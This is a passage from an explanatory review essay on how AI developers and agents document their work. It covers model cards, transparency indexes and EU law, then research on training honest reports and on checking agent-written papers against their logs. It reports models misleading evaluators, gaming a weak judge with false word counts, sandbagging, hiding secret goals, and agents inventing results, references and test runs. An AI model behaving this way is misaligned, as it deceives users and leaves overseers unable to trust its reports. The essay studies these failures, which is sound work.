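It also seems to matter whether people use the form while they can still act on it. The surgical checklist can remind a team to give an antibiotic, whereas the ARRIVE form reached authors after their experiments were over and could only change what they wrote. Struthers and colleagues tested templates that came earlier in the writing, but presumably still too late to change the research. The Ontario results show that good timing isn't enough. The programs with better results also tended to have training and committed staff, so their results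 can't be credited to timing alone.

Coding agents make it easier to combine these features. When an agent submits its report, software can search the log for a test command. If there is none, the software can return the report while the agent can still run the tests.

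## What model cards disclose and leave out

AI developers have their own standard form, the model card, which they usually complete when a model is ready for release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish one or two pages about it under nine headings, and included an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

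| Section | Purpose | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, and which version and type it is | A neural network made in 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | What the model suits and what it does not | Fun uses, such as adding cartoon smiles, but not detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that could affect results | Tested by age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
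| Metrics | Which errors the developer measured, and why | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on, and why | Part of a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can reveal it | Another part of the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Among older men, far more of the "smiling" labels were wrong |
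| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | No results by race or skin type |

The proposal's main point was to report results for separate groups. Suppose a library wants a model that reads handwritten records. One model correctly reads 98% of 900 modern records but only 60% of 100 old ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, which would mislead a librarian who wants to digitize the old records.

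The format also makes an exception for proprietary training data. Mitchell and colleagues ask only for basic details about such data, such as how different groups are represented.

System cards, which large AI companies publish with major releases, are usually much longer than model cards. They concentrate on dangerous capabilities and misuse, and they can cover the tools and safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users, covers attempts to bypass safeguards, false statements, fairness, hacking, autonomy and help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also described training Codex to admit failure in an addendum to a system card.

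### Cards on Hugging Face

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models that developers had put on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, by October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then used a keyword search to see which sections of each card the developer had filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
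|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 26.9% of the filled-in evaluation sections gave results, or about 4% of all cards, though the automatic sorting of sentences may have missed some. These results tended to cover a whole test set rather than separate groups.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether cards affect how much people use a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, with 92 similar models that got no new cards as a control group. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29.0%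 (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it can't easily explain why only one batch improved. The experiment leaves unclear whether cards increase downloads. Downloads are also an odd measure of a card's value, since a frank card should discourage some people from downloading the model.

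### Later counts and automatic cards

Later studies still find large gaps, although they measure different things. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models. Of these, 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information about bias and 32% specified a license. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found much fuller cards in a sample of 100. Over 90% covered the model's design, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand why a model produces a given output. A sample this small may not be typical, particularly if it favors well-known models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that rated the cards of the 1,000 most downloaded models above those of the 1,000 least downloaded.

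Counting filled fields can make documentation look much better than it is. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to turn the information on 97,940 models' Hugging Face pages into standard inventories. Almost every inventory (99.99%) had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that went beyond placeholder text.

The tool also scores each inventory out of 100. It gives 20 points for required fields such as a serial number, which every inventory had. The average score was 54.31, even though the inventories contained, on average, less than a fifth of the model-card information the tool checks for.

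Some of these gaps may come from the tool rather than the cards. It recorded no intended use for any of the models, although Liang and colleagues had found cards that describe one. It may also have inserted some of the placeholder descriptions.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write model cards, and *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a benchmark for comparing systems that do this. A language model could fill many of the empty sections by gathering facts scattered across a paper, the code and the settings. But it can't report results from a test that nobody ran, and it might make them up, as GPT-4o made up details about computer hardware when rewriting checklist answers.

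Simpler software was already writing parts of model cards in 2022. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 (84.8%) matched the template of one of two automatic training tools. These tools also track the carbon emissions from training, so their boilerplate can contain a real measurement. Test software could similarly fill in the test results in an agent's work report, so the agent would have no opportunity to misstate them.

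### What the largest companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, and an AI agent searched separately. The agent found more information than the researchers on an average of 13 indicators per company and less on 8, but it also returned irrelevant material that people had to remove.

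Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

The final scores averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

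| Topic | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Release and updates | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

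Companies were most open with information that customers need or that protects the company. All 13 published their terms of use, for example. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing information about training data, and that companies say little about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage. Neither pressure rules out disclosure, though, since IBM met every indicator on both topics.

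The average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall to 40.69 overstates the decline in transparency because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and some became stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, but now it must list those it specifically trained for. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Reports that the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as high on average as those submitted by companies, partly because they could not include unpublished information.

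Some companies, however, withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta used to disclose the type and number of chips it used, and now discloses only the type. But IBM and Writer raised their scores by 31 and 16 points despite the stricter test.

Public information about agents' safety is scarcer still. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025. They relied on public documents and companies' corrections and did not test the agents. Eight of the 45 kinds concerned safety, and the researchers found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. They found all eight for Anthropic's Claude Code but only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. The developers of 25 agents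 had published no results from their own safety tests.

Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The 2024 edition of the index also found safety information lacking, but it covered more agents and used a substantially different set of questions, so the two editions don't establish a trend.

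### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires documentation for "general-purpose AI models", a category close to foundation models. Developers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and give it to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Finally, they must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, following an official template. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

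These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, newer models should also be subject to penalties from August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties took effect into compliance.

A code of practice, written by 13 independent experts, sets out one way to comply and includes a standard documentation form. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. The other five, including Meta, had not signed, so they must show that they comply in another way.

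Most of this documentation goes to regulators and business customers, so outsiders can't judge its quality. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it. The training-data summary, however, is public, and it covers one of the topics on which companies disclose least. Wan and colleagues expect it to raise scores in future editions. They finished their work before penalties began, and they think the code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Signatories did score 11.2 points higher on average than the other companies, but without IBM the gap would be only about 4 points.

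The code seems to have influenced what companies write about. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Google now covers that risk in its safety framework.

### Boilerplate and visible gaps

Some evidence suggests that fixed headings may encourage developers to use stock phrases. Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' study, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer could satisfy a criterion that checks only whether a section is filled in, without telling the reader anything specific. In the transparency index, Anthropic gave the same one-sentence response to 27 of the 100 indicators, describing the information as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly".

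But developers can use stock phrases and still give real information. About half of the limitations sections for the most downloaded models discussed weaknesses in the data, and about half discussed weaknesses in the model. IBM copied the format of the index's sample answers almost everywhere, yet its answer on risks gives separate test scores for seven kinds of harm. No study compared developers who had standard headings with similar developers who didn't, so it isn't clear that the headings cause boilerplate. Developers on Hugging Face more often left a section out, and over 80% left out the one on limitations.

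There is better evidence that standard headings make omissions visible and comparable. Liang and colleagues could count missing limitations sections because a model card is supposed to have one. Wan and colleagues asked about computing providers in both years, so they could show that OpenAI had stopped naming its provider. Even Anthropic's repeated sentence has some value, since it identifies which 27 items the company is withholding.

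These comparisons take a lot of work, however. The 2025 index took its researchers a year, and it is harder to compare with earlier editions because they changed most of the indicators. As with overdue trial results, publicizing what companies withhold doesn't guarantee that they will disclose it, and companies have been secretive about training data in all three editions.

This is a reason to keep the same headings in agents' reports from job to job and to require agents to write "not run" for any missing check, so that software can find reports that leave a line blank.

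### What a filled section does not prove

A completed section of a model card may still be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that standardization would soon prevent misleading cards. The transparency index doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards companies for disclosing information whether or not it is accurate. IBM, for example, discloses that its model cost about $10 million to build, but an outsider would need the company's accounts to check that.

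Accurate results may also be less informative than they appear. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

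Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well theirs worked.

A card can also go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card covers two versions of a program that rates how toxic online comments are. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly across groups. Anyone relying on a card therefore has to check that it describes the version they are using.

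## Rewarding a report for approval, checkability or honesty

A work report, like a model card, can be complete and still wrong. But a developer who trains an agent also chooses what its reports are rewarded for. Suppose the library agent has changed the fee code without running the tests. The developer could reward its report for persuading the librarian to accept the change, for making the fix easy to check, or for admitting that the agent skipped the tests. Researchers have tried training models toward each of these goals, mostly with arguments, math solutions and short answers instead of work reports.

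### Approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model for approval affects people's judgment. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people usually rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. An output can therefore earn a high reward because people would like it, even if it is wrong.

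In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from before or after training.

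Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the questions, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on users' general preferences between chatbots. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward roughly imitated what they would approve.

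| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After training with the first reward, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing between two answers, which gives an error rate of about 50%.

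The trained models' wrong answers were harder to recognize. The untrained model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, whereas the trained models' arguments were consistent and used more plausible invented evidence. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on those tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become lazier.

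When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

These models were small and are now well out of date, and the time limits were short. The result for programs also follows partly from the setup, because a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will learn to pass simple tests. The question task is closer to a work report, because it rewarded an argument about something the evaluator had little time to check. Jackson and colleagues' reply that real users notice when software fails doesn't apply to claims that users can't test for themselves.

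### Checkability

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded solutions that a weaker reader could check. They used grade-school math problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote the solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

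The prover's prompt set it one of two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earned it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers wanted a verifier that accepted the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejected any wrong solution the sneaky prover could produce.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions from earlier provers higher than incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in both roles against that verifier. They added the prover's new solutions to the examples for the next round, in which a new verifier learned from the tricks that had fooled the last one.

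The reward depended on $v$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch:

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with $v$ values of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and only the first is wrong. Their rewards are −3, 1, −1 and −1. The convincing wrong solution gets the lowest reward, but two correct solutions also get negative rewards because they were less convincing than average.

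Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When training used the verifier, people's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds. By the end, people judged these solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before training, and more of the solutions were correct.

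The clearer solutions were less often correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The method also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. People caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, although the researchers describe this test as a pilot with design flaws.

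The verifier's approval alone was a poor target. In another version without the roles, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover's accuracy fell below 20% in early rounds, although later verifiers generally took longer to fool.

The size of the verifier mattered too. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two were equal, the prover was accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answers, and they retrained the verifier on solutions that had fooled it. A weak judge without those two protections is easier to exploit, which would explain the apparent conflict with the rubric experiments, where a stronger judge was plainly better.

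### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had increased the loss of accuracy by using one text both to solve the problem and to explain the answer. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) divided the job between two models. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer.

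| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Its solutions also became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check. Their single-model version did much worse than the solver, and the gap was far bigger than the one Kirchner and colleagues found. Kim and Lee suggest this may be partly because the single model couldn't reason before writing its proof.

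A developer could likewise have one agent do the work and another write it up. But a work report has to describe what the agent did, whereas the translator only has to reach the same final answer, and a proof can be valid even if nobody found the answer that way. A neat explanation of why the library's new date comparison is right would be easy to check, yet it could leave the librarian wrongly believing that the agent had run the tests.

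### How confessions work

A report that has to satisfy a user may leave out what the user most needs to know. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behavior. According to a Chinese news report by 李, *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"*, one case involved a model that couldn't find some data, made up plausible values, and didn't reveal this until someone asked directly.

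A confession makes that question routine. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which the company tested on a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. The model first answers the user, and the answer is scored in the usual way, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A new message then asks for a confession with three parts:

- a list of the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones
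- an assessment of whether it met each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls

A separate judge scores only the confession, based on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well it covers uncertainties. This score never changes the reward for the answer. Penalizing a model for admitting faults can teach it to hide them.

Suppose the library agent writes "All 43 tests pass" without running any, and the first judge believes it. If the agent then admits in its confession that it skipped the tests, it earns reward for the admission and keeps the reward for the false report. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in and still keep what they gained.

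So confessions don't discourage the false report, but they give the developer a way to find it. If the work report itself earned credit for admissions, an agent might learn to skip the tests and say so. Confessions avoid this problem because their reward applies only to the confession's text, so the agent isn't directly rewarded for having something to confess.

OpenAI ran tests designed to make the model break instructions, cheat or invent facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a percentage of all cases, including those where the model complied, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

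### When honesty earns more

The judge of the confession can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that this is less likely because admitting a fault is usually easier than defending a lie. If a model deliberately cheated on a test, it can show how, and verifying that is easier for the judge than searching the whole answer for problems.

Let $a$ be the probability that the judge gives credit for an honest admission, and $b$ the probability that it gives credit for a false denial. Honesty earns more on average when

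$$a > b$$

which is the earlier inequality for a false claim, adapted to a judge that can be wrong about either statement. In Barak and colleagues' example, a model faces a programming task so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance. The trick earns more. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time, but if an honest admission convinces it more than half the time, confessing earns more.

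This condition may not hold for every judge. A judge that reads only the confession might accept "I ran the tests" and "I didn't run the tests" equally often, in which case $a$ equals $b$ and training favors neither statement. A judge that demands evidence for admissions but not for denials would favor lying. The argument also applies only if the model knows about its fault. In Yang and colleagues' database case, the agent apparently believed its repair had worked, so it had no known fault to admit.

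### Fooling a judge that can't count

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required word count after each sentence. It put "(12)" after "Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly", which has 11 words.

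As training continued, the judge missed more of the answers that broke the word limits. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures. Barak and colleagues argue that this happened because even a weak judge can confirm a fault once a confession identifies it.

It seems unlikely that the model reached this result by learning to confess to everything, because its confessions were also highly accurate when the answer met the limits. Still, a judge can see a wrong word count in the text itself, but would need the log to confirm that an agent had skipped its tests.

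### Before and after confession training

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. They used several tests that differed from the training tasks, each meant to provoke a particular bad behavior. Another judge, told which behavior to look for, sorted the confessions by whether the model named the behavior as the reason it had failed a goal, mentioned it elsewhere, said it was unsure, left it out or denied it.

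Training made little difference when the behavior hadn't occurred, because the model already denied it or didn't mention it in most cases. When the behavior had occurred, the trained model was more likely to report that the behavior had made it fail a goal, and less likely to say it was unsure.

The results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues inspected the apparent failures and found most were borderline cases in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

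The confession is enough warning for a user who only wants to know whether to trust the answers. But a developer investigating sandbagging still lacks the most important fact, which is whether the mistakes were deliberate, because deliberate and ordinary mistakes call for different responses.

### Would the model have confessed anyway?

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questions whether the training made the model more honest. OpenAI's training tasks gave the model no particular reason to lie in its confessions, so it may have confessed honestly from the start. The later tests provoked bad behavior, but they didn't clearly pressure the model to hide it. Marks suspects the trained model improved mainly by becoming more thorough.

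The method's developers accept much of this. They agree that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without the training, and when they examined its failures to confess, they found none where it had deliberately left something out. They also hadn't chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions, as they acknowledge. But they reject the suggestion that the model had merely learned the training judge's preferences, because the tests used a different judge with different instructions.

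The training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, so the model may have learned to write more, which would give the second judge more sentences to read as an admission. If so, false confessions should also have increased, and on some tests they did, slightly. A confession is a required format, so a model can learn to pad it like any other report.

The developers' best reply is the word-count experiment, where the model learned to fool one judge while becoming more open with the other. But they didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, though they expect the confessions' accuracy would have stayed flat. Marks weakly expects it would have risen anyway, since a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognizing it. If Marks is right, the experiment doesn't show that rewarding confessions made the model more honest. A second useful comparison would start with a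 model that lies when asked to confess and test whether confession training stops it.

Even on Marks's reading, the training is useful, because more thorough confessions help a developer find skipped tests. The dispute matters more for future agents that might have a reason to hide something, because thoroughness alone wouldn't make them tell the truth.

A small replication with Qwen3-8B points to thoroughness too. In models without confession training, most incorrect confessions disappeared when the prompt made the model number every word before confessing. Over 100 steps of confession training, the model's confessions became more honest. They stayed honest when the instructions described a reviewer who liked confident answers or warned that failed answers would count against the model. Honesty collapsed only when the instructions explicitly told the model to claim full compliance.

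In the replication, a program counted the words and set the reward for the confession, so the experiment doesn't test whether a weak judge is good enough. The prompt also asked the model to write a word count after each sentence, so the model didn't discover the trick for itself.

### Practice in admitting mistakes

Self-report fine-tuning is a more direct approach that trains a model on examples of mistakes and admissions. For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In all 770 examples, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the replies.

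They then gave the model longer tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret. In one, it had to book travel for a group while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterward, it nearly always admitted to one and almost never claimed one it didn't have. The F1 score, which combines these two results, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. When questioned further, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training did not reduce its ability to carry out the secret goals.

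Much of the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only on the honest replies, without teaching it to give the false answers. The model already replied honestly to such questions before this training, so there was little to correct. This supports Marks's point that honesty training needs cases where the model would otherwise be dishonest. The effect also mostly disappeared when the model learned to admit errors on questions where it believed its wrong answers were right, so learning to repeat the correct verdict is evidently different from learning to report what it knows.

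The training also reduced how often the model followed a developer's instruction when it conflicted with a user's, from 72% to 61%. The developer had instructed the model to keep the goal secret, so some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience instead of greater honesty. The secret goals also came from the prompt, and a model might find it harder to describe a goal it had acquired in training.

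These methods train the same weights the model uses for its work, so teaching it to report honestly could also affect that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that stay switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves. Other evidence suggests that honesty doesn't need a separate channel. In experiments by Marks's group, general honesty training raised the average honesty rate across five tests from 27% to 52%, and training a special honest-only section of the output did no better.

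### Faults the form doesn't cover

An honest confession can miss a fault if nothing in the form prompts the model to look for it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may reveal problems that nobody anticipated. In their tests, a monitor looking for signs of particular influences on a model's answers often did worse when given confessions than when given the reasoning. But a confession can help when the model produces no written reasoning or when people can't follow it.

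In the library example, a confession might correctly state that the agent fixed the fee, added a test and ran all the tests. If the agent had also changed the reminder emails, the confession's list of instructions might not mention them. The form asks about unstated goals, but the agent would have to recognize "don't change anything else" as one of them. A longer form could ask about unrequested changes, but whoever writes it would have to think of that question first.

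## Checking reports against work records

A work record can reveal faults that no form covers, because software logs an agent's commands regardless of what the agent later reports. In the library example, the list of changed files would include the reminder emails even if the agent left them out of its confession. The best measurements of how much such records help come from research papers written by AI agents, which are long work reports on experiments that the reader didn't watch.

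### Reviewing papers with and without the records

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents topics in 13 areas of computer science. Each agent produced three papers per area, for a total of 117. The agents chose their own questions, ran the experiments and wrote the papers in a simple setup called ResearchArena.

An automated reviewer from Stanford scored each paper on a ten-point scale, using only the manuscript. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and result files. Two of the researchers also inspected each paper alongside its files.

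| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match the records | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too small experiments | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Papers that departed from the plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |

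When the reviewer saw only the manuscript, Claude Code's papers scored close to 5.42, the average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But the reviewer barely separated papers that ICLR had accepted from those it had rejected, giving them average scores of 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. In human reviewers' scores for the same papers, the gap was 1.52 points.

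The lower scores in the second round don't isolate the effect of seeing the records, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. The new instructions required reviewers to reject any paper whose numbers didn't match the result files. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence. It found that in some papers, Kimi Code had invented results or reported baselines (existing methods used for comparison) that it had never run. Other mismatches were in the method, such as a component that the paper described but the code did not contain.

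The agents' writing guide required every number to match the experiment results exactly and every reference to be real, so stating these rules was clearly not enough to prevent the inventions. The guide also required a table comparing the new method with all the baselines, which an agent can fill in without running any experiments. Every agent had the guide, so the study can't show whether requiring the table encouraged the inventions.

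The small experiments are more a weakness of the research than of the reporting, since Codex, for example, often called its papers pilot studies. Agents also departed from their plans in ways such as leaving baselines out of the code and never running follow-up tests. Kimi Code planned the most experiments (13.2 per paper, compared with 5.7 for Codex) but spent the least time overall. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

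### What the logs add

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because the same model judged the same papers with and without the work records. The papers came from two automated research systems. For each of four faults, the model judged whether the fault was present in 200 examples, half of which had it.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
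|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing which runs to report by their test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Checking the paper alone was hardly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. For some faults, the study's design partly explains this. The researchers found too few natural cases of leaked test data, so they planted the fault by editing the code and logs, and the paper may have contained no trace of it. But selective reporting, like outcome switching in clinical trials, is hard to see in a paper even when it occurs naturally, because readers see only the runs that the agent reported.

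Even with the logs, the model caught only 78% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound papers. If 10 papers in 100 had a fault, it would flag about 8 of those and 27 of the 90 sound ones. A newer model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one tested, but a model with error rates like these is suitable only for deciding which papers a person should examine.

### Newer agents and misattributed numbers

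Later models have improved, but very unevenly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed Into the Unknown, a benchmark for which nine newer agents each wrote 15 papers in the computational and physical sciences. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with the agent's files, and a paper passed the integrity check only if it met every criterion. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers by the other six agents, which included Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, passed.

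This test is strict, since Fable 5 met about two-thirds of the criteria on average. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the ranking seems more reliable than the pass rates.

The agents rarely cheated outright, such as by writing a result directly into the code. More often, their papers didn't match the work they had done. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, and about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. People make this mistake too. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues present Kimi Code's 72% as its rate of departures from the plan, but their results section shows that it is the rate of fake references.

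A check that only searched the agent's files for each reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. In one case, a paper reported a model's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. It repeats the comparison with slightly different numbers as decoys. If the true result is 0.4583, for example, 0.4573 should not match equally well. People agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only about 23% of results. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so treating "not certified" as "false" would penalize many true claims. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes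 a system that reruns agents' code, avoids this confusion by recording blocked checks separately from mismatches.

### Citing the kindest review

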